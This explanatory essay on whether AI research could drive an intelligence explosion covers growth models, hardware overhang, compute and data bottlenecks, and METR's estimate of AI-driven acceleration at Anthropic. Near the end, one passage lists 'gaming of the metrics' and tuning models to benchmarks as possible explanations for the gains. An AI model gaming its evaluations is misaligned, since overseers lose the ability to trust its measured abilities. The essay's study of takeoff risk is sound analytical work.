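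The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case of this kind in 1985. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs doing this work then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. If the times instead fell more slowly, to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the first, their total would grow without limit, and speed would remain finite at every date.

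Generation times probably can't shrink indefinitely. Ord estimates that a round of improvement takes seconds if it redesigns the software around a model, months if it improves pre-training, and decades if it replaces the technology used to print chips. The fastest rounds affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so their gains would soon run out if nothing else improved.

Davidson and Houlden tested whether the need to train new models would slow the explosion they modelled. They assumed that each time the pace of software progress doubled, developers would use one doubling of efficiency to halve their training time. Retraining barely changed the chance of three years of progress in one year, which was 57 per cent with it and 56 per cent without. But the test allowed training to keep getting shorter as progress accelerated, so it doesn't show what would happen if training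 time reached a minimum.

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. As AI takes over research, generation times fall from human to machine timescales, and progress accelerates. Once generation times can't fall further, progress continues at a fast but steady exponential rate if each round still multiplies ability by the same factor. Ability eventually levels off as AI approaches some limit set by its hardware, algorithms or data.

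The speed of the steady phase depends on the minimum generation time and the gain from each generation. If the minimum is one month and each generation doubles effective compute, growth reaches about 4,000-fold a year, or 3.6 levels. If the minimum is three months, with the same gain, growth is only 16-fold a year, not much faster than the recent tenfold. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning.

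## Hardware growth: what more chips would and would not speed up

Most of the growth models in the last section hold the stock of chips fixed, but Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. It has grown both because buyers are spending more and because each dollar buys more computing power. Epoch AI's chip sales data, in 2025 dollars, can be used to separate the two effects.

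| Year | Spending on AI chips | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in compute bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | | | |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.1-fold |

Most of the growth in 2024 came from higher spending, while better chips contributed slightly more than half of the growth in 2025. Performance per dollar has risen by an average of 49 per cent a year since 2023, but it barely changed until mid-2024, then began roughly doubling each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Broadcom shipped 65 per cent more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The total computing power of those shipments doubled, so the average chip was about 20 per cent more powerful.

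Computing power at the largest sites has grown at a similar pace to the total stock. By Epoch AI's count, the record for one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. The record for electrical power has doubled only every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so computing power per watt at the record-setting sites has grown about 1.4-fold a year.

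The compute used in training runs has grown faster still, about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. Training runs can grow faster than the world's stock of chips only while each new run uses a larger share of that stock or lasts longer.

### Money, power and factories

The leading companies have also been taking a larger share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total about tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the total and their share keeps growing by a third each year, they will have about 80 per cent within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips.

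Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of world output. If performance per dollar keeps rising 49 per cent a year, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold each year to quadruple the compute bought annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual spending would reach $19 trillion in 2030, between a sixth and a fifth of current world output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Even if spending stayed flat, the stock of chips would keep growing for years.

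Electricity is another limit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* calculates that the AI chips sold by the time of its release would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting the rest of the data centre. OpenAI's data centre capacity alone grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. In 2025, Epoch AI projected that, if trends continued, the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

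Chip supply responds slowly to demand because an advanced factory usually takes at least two years to build and equip. In the short run, a surge in demand mostly raises prices. The price of renting AI chips rose about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026.

### What ten times the chips would do

More hardware raises the level of AI slowly if developers use it only for larger training runs. Judging from released models, ten times the effective compute adds 5 to 15 ECI points. Hardware growth of 3.3 times a year would by itself add about 3 to 8 points a year, compared with the 14 points a year the best models have been gaining. A one-off tenfold jump, as in the example at the start, makes every later level arrive sooner but does not change the time between levels.

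That example left out the effect of chips on research. With ten times the chips, a developer can run ten times as many AI researchers, though each is no more capable than before. If λ, the allowance for duplicated effort, is 0.6 and research needs only labour, progress becomes about four times as fast. Epoch AI estimates that the supply of AI labour, measured as the world's capacity to run AI agents, grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for the computing power of the chips.

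A developer can do better still by dividing the extra chips between training and running models. Epoch AI describes the combined effect with the formula

output = constant × I × T^c

where I is the compute that runs the model and T is the compute that trained it. The exponent c is around 1, though very uncertain. If it is exactly 1, doubling the chips doubles the number of copies and makes each copy twice as productive, so total output quadruples. The trade-off between training and running a model usually holds over only a few orders of magnitude, so these gains eventually run out.

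Extra chips also allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. Suppose experiments and human researchers contribute equally to progress and λ is again 0.6. Ten times the experiment compute would double the pace of algorithmic progress at first, from a threefold improvement a year to a ninefold one. The pace would fall back as the easier ideas ran out. If doubling all research inputs eventually doubles efficiency, the algorithms would end up about three times as efficient as they would have been without the extra chips. At a cost ratio of 10, the tenfold jump in hardware would therefore add about one and a half levels instead of one.

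### The hardware overhang

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that plentiful hardware could make takeoff sudden, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the same possibility in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If chips become cheap and abundant before anyone works out how to write human-level AI, the world will already have enough of them to run huge numbers of copies of the first such system, or fewer copies very fast. This surplus is called a hardware overhang. The cost of each further step in intelligence hardly matters to the argument, because the first human-level system would immediately provide an enormous workforce.

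The usual reply is that AI has not developed this way. Developers reach each new level by training on about as many chips as they can afford, so there is no large stock of unused chips that a better program could run on. But by Epoch AI's figures, the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. OpenAI had 10 to 15 per cent, so after a breakthrough it could in principle get 7 to 10 times as many chips.

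Most of the remaining chips are already in use, for example to serve cloud customers and select what people see on social media, so a developer would have to outbid their current users. Chips can change hands quickly, though. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A tenfold gain from taking over other users' chips would matter, but it is far smaller than the overhang Bostrom had in mind.

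A smaller overhang appears whenever a developer finishes training a model, because training takes tens of thousands of chips and running one copy takes a few dozen. If a company trains a model on 50,000 chips and each copy needs 50, it can run 1,000 copies as soon as training ends. With fewer chips, it could not have trained the model. The number of AI researchers can therefore rise abruptly when a model reaches human level, even if every chip was in use the day before.

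A deliberate pause in AI development could create a larger overhang. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which computing power keeps doubling every six months. After two years, developers would have 16 times the compute. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress, so research would resume at four times its earlier speed. A country six months behind a halted leader would need 12 months to catch up if it began when the pause did, but less than 6 months if it began two years later. These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on chip production continuing during the pause, which an agreement could also restrict.

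### AI that speeds up chip progress

Hardware can keep raising the growth rate of effective compute only if its own growth accelerates. Hardware growth does accelerate in Solomonoff's 1985 example, where the first doubling of computer speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, so all the doublings fit within four years. Even if each level of AI takes ten times the compute of the last, the first level takes about 3.6 years, the second about four months and the third about two weeks.

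One objection is that chip progress has needed more and more research. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density doubled some 20 times over that period, about once every two years, so each doubling took about 15 per cent more research than the one before. In Solomonoff's loop, however, the speed of research doubles each time, so each doubling would take about 57 per cent as long as the last instead of 50 per cent. This moves the limit only from 4 years to about 4.7.

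Manufacturing is a much more serious obstacle. Suppose that one of the two years in the first round goes to designing the chips and the other to making and installing them, and that AI speeds up only the design. The rounds then take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.25 years and so on, but never less than one year. After four years, computers are only about five times as fast, and from then on their speed only slightly more than doubles each year. At a cost ratio of 10, that is about 0.3 levels a year, less than hardware growth provides today.

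Robots and better factory planning might shorten the manufacturing stage, but they would have to be built and installed first. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish feedback through software, through better chip designs and through the production of more chips. Existing factories can produce new chip designs, but making many more chips requires new factories. Ord estimates that replacing the technology used to print chips takes decades, so a purely hardware-driven runaway within a year is very unlikely. Hardware feedback could still speed up progress over several years, particularly if AI made the economy rich enough to pay for many more factories.

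### Research on a fixed stock of chips

If hardware cannot grow quickly, a very fast takeoff has to come mainly from software, and testing new algorithms takes compute. The question is how far better researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists often use a formula such as

pace of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where K is the compute for experiments, L is the amount of research labour, and both are 1 today. The number ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is below zero and K stays at 1, even unlimited labour cannot raise the pace above 2^(1/|ρ|). Economists also express this as the elasticity of substitution σ, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ).

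| ρ | σ | Greatest possible speedup with fixed compute |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 0 or more | 1 or more | No limit |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates σ from how much compute per employee OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period. If the companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, compute and labour are probably good substitutes. Interpreting the data this way, Whitfill and Wu found a σ of 2.58, which implies that a shortage of compute would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

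Their other version counts experiments instead of raw compute. As the best models grow, testing an idea at close to full scale takes more compute, so the price of each large experiment has risen even though the price of each operation has fallen. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, as one would expect if large experiments were essential. This version gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would bring no extra progress.

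The two versions differ on whether a useful experiment has to grow with the largest model. The data cannot settle this, because there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff figures include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a report on OpenAI in 2024. But Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* mentions research that found most research and development compute went to experiments and data production, not final training runs. If the ratio has changed over time, the estimate for large experiments could be badly wrong, because assuming a constant ratio means assuming a constant number of such experiments.

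Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) had already replied to the argument that progress depends on large experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at any given level of capability on the same chips. Researchers may also be able to predict the results of large runs from small ones. Davidson adds that algorithmic progress has not slowed, even though training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute for a decade, leaving room for fewer full-scale experiments.

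This last point is good evidence against a σ of zero. It is weaker evidence about research on fixed hardware, because compute for smaller experiments also grew enormously over that decade. Some of the improvements in released models depended on scale, which also counts against the idea that small experiments are enough. Davidson accepts this in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) and suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast with constant training compute. That would halve r, which could be enough to prevent an explosion.

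Davidson also doubts that economists' estimates from other industries apply to AI. Those estimates imply a ρ between about −1.2 and −0.15, but they come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a small survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best at their company instead of the median.

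Davidson finds a maximum speedup below 10 implausible and thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. If so, limited compute would do little to slow an explosion at first but could stop it after a few orders of magnitude of progress. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year on fixed hardware. Both this range and the lower limit of 10 on the maximum speedup are based on judgement.

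According to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, if hardware is fixed and experiment compute makes up two-thirds of research input, the returns to research fall to about a third of what they would otherwise be, which puts r below 1. But this calculation assumes that each experiment is equally valuable no matter how capable the AI researchers become.

### Getting more from each experiment

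Better researchers can save compute by choosing more informative experiments and abandoning failures sooner. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight AI research problems, including selecting training data and making models resistant to hostile prompts. The AI model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent wrote the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem.

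Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experiment compute as the best human attempt on each problem. It typically needed about 17 hours to match a result that took the expert 40. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. A 2.3-fold efficiency gain is equivalent to about eight months of hardware growth at 3.3-fold a year, at least on these problems.

The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Recently, it has doubled with every 4.6-point gain on the ECI, a measure of general capability. If this trend continued and ten times the effective compute added 5 to 15 points, it would also make experiments between 2 and 10 times as productive. Each level could then require ten times as much compute as the last, and faster research could still offset a large part of the increase.

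Jaffe and Sherburn put this trend into two existing models of AI progress. In the AI Futures Project's model, the chance that better experimental judgement alone would cause an accelerating loop rose from 51 to 88 per cent. In the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, progress would sustain itself across most of the plausible range of returns to better researchers if AI ran all the research. If human researchers still received a third of research spending, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 per cent of spending.

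These calculations assume that the trend continues and carries over to research at the leading companies. The benchmark's problems fit on one chip and give quick, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, two models' efficiency fell by about half, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few problems. The benchmark also doesn't measure how well models choose which problems are worth solving. None of 540 final submissions from AI models contained a component new to the literature, and most of the best ones combined known techniques.

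Another measure from the same test, the quality of the models' final results relative to the experts', has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. A model can reach a human's best result much sooner than the human did and still end with one only slightly better, because further experiments bring smaller and smaller gains. This slower trend may matter more for a takeoff, which requires better results than people can get.

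Extra thinking might also replace some experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 reason for much longer between experiments, it began predicting numerical results and setting conditions for stopping a run early. Its efficiency rose by 38 per cent, though the interval for that gain includes zero, and its total cost rose by 53 per cent. This is direct but weak evidence that AI labour can make up for a shortage of experiment compute.

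### The dispute over training data

More chips and better researchers may not help if developers lack suitable training data. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that recent models improved mainly because of more and better data, not because they learn more from each example. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that the necessary practice data does not exist for most tasks, so a more efficient learning algorithm would have nothing to learn from.

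The shortage could also affect AI research. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, told Transformer that much of the skill involved exists only in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has run. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, said the work depends on scarce human experts and that rushing it produces poor material.

Davidson replies that better software means getting the same ability from less data as well as less compute. Automated researchers could look for a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's. Such algorithms tend to work across subjects even when the skills learned with them do not transfer. AlphaZero's learning method, for example, worked for both chess and Go. AI could also make its own training material by thinking for longer or by setting problems whose answers are easy to check.

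Davidson accepts that a lack of data will slow progress. Once AI surpasses the best human experts, developers can no longer improve it by having it copy them. AI would also understand its own inventions less well at first than today's methods, which it learned from millions of human explanations. But Davidson expects these handicaps to make every step harder by about the same factor. In the earlier example with a growth exponent of 1.2, if every level takes 50 per cent longer, five levels take 44 months instead of 29, but each level still takes only 63 per cent as long as the one before.

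The argument fails if data problems slow progress more at each level. In the same example, progress would not accelerate at all if they made each level a further 58 per cent slower than the one before. That could happen if better training data took more and more compute to produce. Davidson's answer is plausible for mathematics and programming, where computers can check the results, but much less plausible for work whose results take months to judge, including some AI research.

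## What has been measured inside AI companies

The growth models depend on how much AI speeds up AI research. AI companies hold most of the data on this, but two of them shared some in 2026. Anthropic let METR examine its internal records for eleven weeks, and OpenAI released figures on how often its models complete research tasks without help.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November and covers work at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR accepted no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models. It saw test scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute,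 staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents, and it interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

The main measurement, by METR, uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had reported a speedup of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

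Based on everything METR saw, most of its staff on the project think Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR had considered a marked acceleration unlikely because returns diminish and progress depends on growing compute, so other inputs would have had to increase enormously to produce one.

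METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times the old pace. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Employees told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers, though METR saw some signs that AI will soon contribute more on its own.

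### Faster software or cheaper gains

If training compute did not grow faster, either software progress sped up or each step on the index began to require a smaller multiple of effective compute.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that effective compute has been growing tenfold a year in recent AI progress. Suppose that this was the rate before October 2025, and that hardware and software each supplied a factor of about 3.2. If the cost ratio and the growth of hardware have stayed the same since then, all of the extra speed must have come from faster software progress.

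| Pace compared with before | Yearly growth in effective compute | Yearly growth from software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 1.3 | 20-fold | 6.3-fold |
| 1.9 | 79-fold | 25-fold |
| 3 | 1,000-fold | 316-fold |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 looks fairly narrow, but it covers a 50-fold range in the yearly growth of software efficiency.

Suppose instead that effective compute kept growing tenfold a year. Then a step on the index that used to require multiplying effective compute by 10 would now require multiplying it by only 3.4. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers might reduce the compute needed for each step in mathematics and programming while doing much less for other abilities.

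The two explanations have different implications for takeoff. Faster software growth could be the feedback the growth models describe, but a lower cost ratio could come from a new training method whose gains will run out. Both could be true at once, and an index of test scores can't separate them.

METR's finding is also limited to training compute. Anthropic's compute for experiments or for running AI agents may have grown faster, especially in a year when it rented an entire data centre from xAI. More of either would speed up software progress, so some of the acceleration may still depend on hardware.

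### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic's employees give much higher figures for their own productivity. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That is double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

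METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own previous research showing that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. In a separate survey by METR (2026), respondents thought AI tools had made them 3 times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

Code output is easier to count than productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers each contributed 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone must have made each researcher more than twice as productive, if the extra code is as good and concise as the old code. Others at METR disagree with the calculation.

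Davidson and Houlden's model gives a way to compare these figures with METR's estimate. If labour and experiments contribute equally to software progress, researchers who work 12 times as fast make it about 3.5 times as fast (the square root of 12). If software previously supplied half of all progress and hardware progress continues at its old rate, overall progress becomes (3.5 + 1) ÷ 2, or about 2.2, times as fast.

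| Speedup of each researcher | Speedup of software progress | Speedup of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

So a 12-fold gain for individuals is compatible with a doubling for the company. But for AI alone to have multiplied the overall pace by 1.8, each researcher would have to work about 7 times as fast, and in April 2026 an outside researcher thought even 4 times very unlikely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interpreted the 4-fold claim to mean that AI was as useful as giving every technical employee four hours for each hour worked. Anthropic's newer models may have brought the required 7-fold gain. Otherwise, either research depends more on labour than the calculation assumes, or AI contributed less to the acceleration than METR guesses.

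### How reliable the estimate is

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal, and that the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

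The published estimate also depends on how METR analyses the scores. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different choices, and 1.1 would be almost no acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's early scores understate how good its models were then, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

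A slow baseline period makes later progress look faster, and METR gives reasons to think Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low. According to Epoch AI, the industry-wide ECI had already started rising faster in April 2024, near the start of METR's baseline period. If Anthropic benefited from the same changes later than its rivals, part of its doubling is catch-up.

The AECI also focuses on tasks with easily checked results, so it may exaggerate progress in AI's wider usefulness. But METR also lists reasons its estimate could be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen further recently, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects on real work.

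METR saw no sign that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, training compute, experiment compute or data would stop further progress over the next 12 months. That would be an important finding, given the dispute over experiments and data, but METR has little confidence in it. METR changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

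Anthropic's estimate is similar. In August, its public risk report put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 but called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Their agreement is only modest support for the estimate, because both used Anthropic's data.

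METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks". His statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

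### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's data make AI look less capable of working alone. The company grouped its internal research tasks by how long they would take a person, and recorded how often its models finished them with and without human help. As Naam points out, the models succeeded unaided on only 86 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. July's results were close to the average for the period.

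Benchmarks suggest much longer horizons. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete three-hour coding tasks 80 per cent of the time. Using Epoch AI's rule of thumb for converting ECI points into time horizons, Naam calculated horizons of about 4 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which are 16 and 44 times the horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks. Naam accepts that the tasks are not directly comparable, but concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder for AI than the benchmarks imply.

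This is consistent with METR's finding, because AI can greatly speed up people's work without being able to work alone. Suppose a four-hour project consists of 16 steps that would each take a researcher 15 minutes, and that AI gets each step right 86 per cent of the time. If one uncorrected error ruins the project, AI working alone succeeds only about 9 per cent of the time. Now suppose a researcher spends 3 minutes checking each step and redoes the 14 per cent that are wrong. The average time per step is 3 + 0.14 × 15, or 5.1 minutes, so the project goes almost three times as fast.

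The example assumes that checking is quick and reliable. If checking a step took as long as doing it, AI would save no time. Programming suits this way of working because tests catch many errors quickly, while a flaw in a research plan may go unnoticed for weeks.

Anthropic's data fit the same pattern. According to Naam, AI collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of research and development tasks at the company but completed none on its own. Naam sees this as evidence that full automation is far off. That inference is reasonable for long projects, although OpenAI's flat results in 2026 may partly reflect staff giving better models harder work. OpenAI's figures also cover tasks at a different company from Anthropic and stop in July, before Anthropic finished training the newest models METR assessed.

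Human checking limits the feedback loop more as AI improves. In the example, even perfect AI would make the project only 5 times as fast if the researcher still spent 3 minutes checking each step. A larger speedup would require more reliable models that need less checking, or AI that can do the checking itself.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

Hanson does not take Anthropic's gains at face value. On his blog Overcoming Bias, he lists explanations others have offered, including a one-time jump, saturated benchmarks, gaming of the metrics and a shift of training compute towards reinforcement learning.

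A shift towards reinforcement learning would fit METR's finding that training compute did not grow faster. If reinforcement learning's share of training compute rises from 5 to 50 per cent, the compute it uses rises tenfold with no change in the total. After that, its share can at most double. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post from earlier in 2026, predicted that *METR Time Horizons* would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. METR saw how Anthropic divided its training compute, so it could have tested this explanation, but the figures aren't public.

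Saturation can distort the index because small changes near the top of a benchmark have a large effect on it. Going from 98 to 99 per cent doubles the odds of a correct answer, which is as large a gain as going from 50 to 67 per cent. A few corrected questions could therefore look like a substantial improvement. Tuning models to the tests could also distort the index, but the tuning would have to increase over time to explain an acceleration, because a constant amount would raise every score and leave the pace unchanged.

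A one-time jump is harder to dismiss. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought an immediate jump in ability as well as a faster trend. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's public models alone could support the view that Claude Mythos was a single step up and the pace has otherwise stayed the same, but he argues that including the unreleased models rules this out. They are useful evidence, but three models completed within about four months are unlikely to be independent of each other.

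Hanson also mentions the possibility that the data really show diminishing returns to money or hardware. This is compatible with METR's result. In the calculation above, returns diminish steeply, since researchers have to become 9 times as fast to double the pace of progress, but progress still speeds up.

### How forecasters responded

Many forecasters took METR's result as a reason to expect powerful AI sooner. Mowshowitz writes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, projected from the trend in Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might nearly automate it by the end of that year.

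Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's result could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he says the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck. This extrapolation and Todd's both rest on Anthropic's data, so neither is independent support for a fast takeoff. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from her colleagues' report that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

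Whether events are following *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, depends on the measure. Mowshowitz compares METR's twofold speedup with the scenario and finds reality several months ahead. Naam compares time horizons and finds reality far behind, because the scenario had AI completing 11-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time by July 2026. The speed of research matters more for takeoff, but the scenario's later stages also need AI that can work for long periods without help.

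### A jump or a sustained loop

A year of data from one company can show that its progress sped up, but a self-sustaining loop requires the pace to keep rising. METR's figure of 1.9 is an average since October 2025. If the pace had climbed steadily from 1 to 2 over that year, the average would be about 1.5. An average of 1.9 suggests either that most of the increase came early or that the current pace is well above 2. METR's view that other causes mattered a lot in late 2025 fits an early jump, while the signs of further recent growth fit a rising pace.

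More data would help, but only a strong loop would be easy to recognise. Suppose a level is again a tenfold increase in effective compute, and the doubled pace has cut the time for one level from 12 months to 6. The table shows how long the next three levels would take, using the growth exponents from the earlier models.

| Growth exponent p | Months for the next three levels | Total |
|---|---|---|
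| 1.2 | 3.8, 2.4, 1.5 | 8 months |
| 1.05 | 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 | 14 months |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6 | 18 months |
| 0.8 | 9.5, 15, 24 | 48 months |

With an exponent of 1.2, the acceleration would be obvious within a year. With 1.05, which corresponds to Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of the returns to research, AI would gain about 2.4 levels in the next year, compared with 2 at a steady pace. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty in METR's current estimate, so a weak but self-sustaining loop could look like a one-off jump for some time.

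Even a clear acceleration would not show that software alone could sustain the loop, because Anthropic keeps adding chips. To find out, researchers would need to separate the gains due to AI's help from those due to more compute for experiments and AI agents. METR had access to some of the necessary data, including spending on AI agents and the efficiency of successive training methods. Publishing those figures regularly, even after a delay, would let outsiders estimate whether each improvement in AI was speeding up research more than the last.
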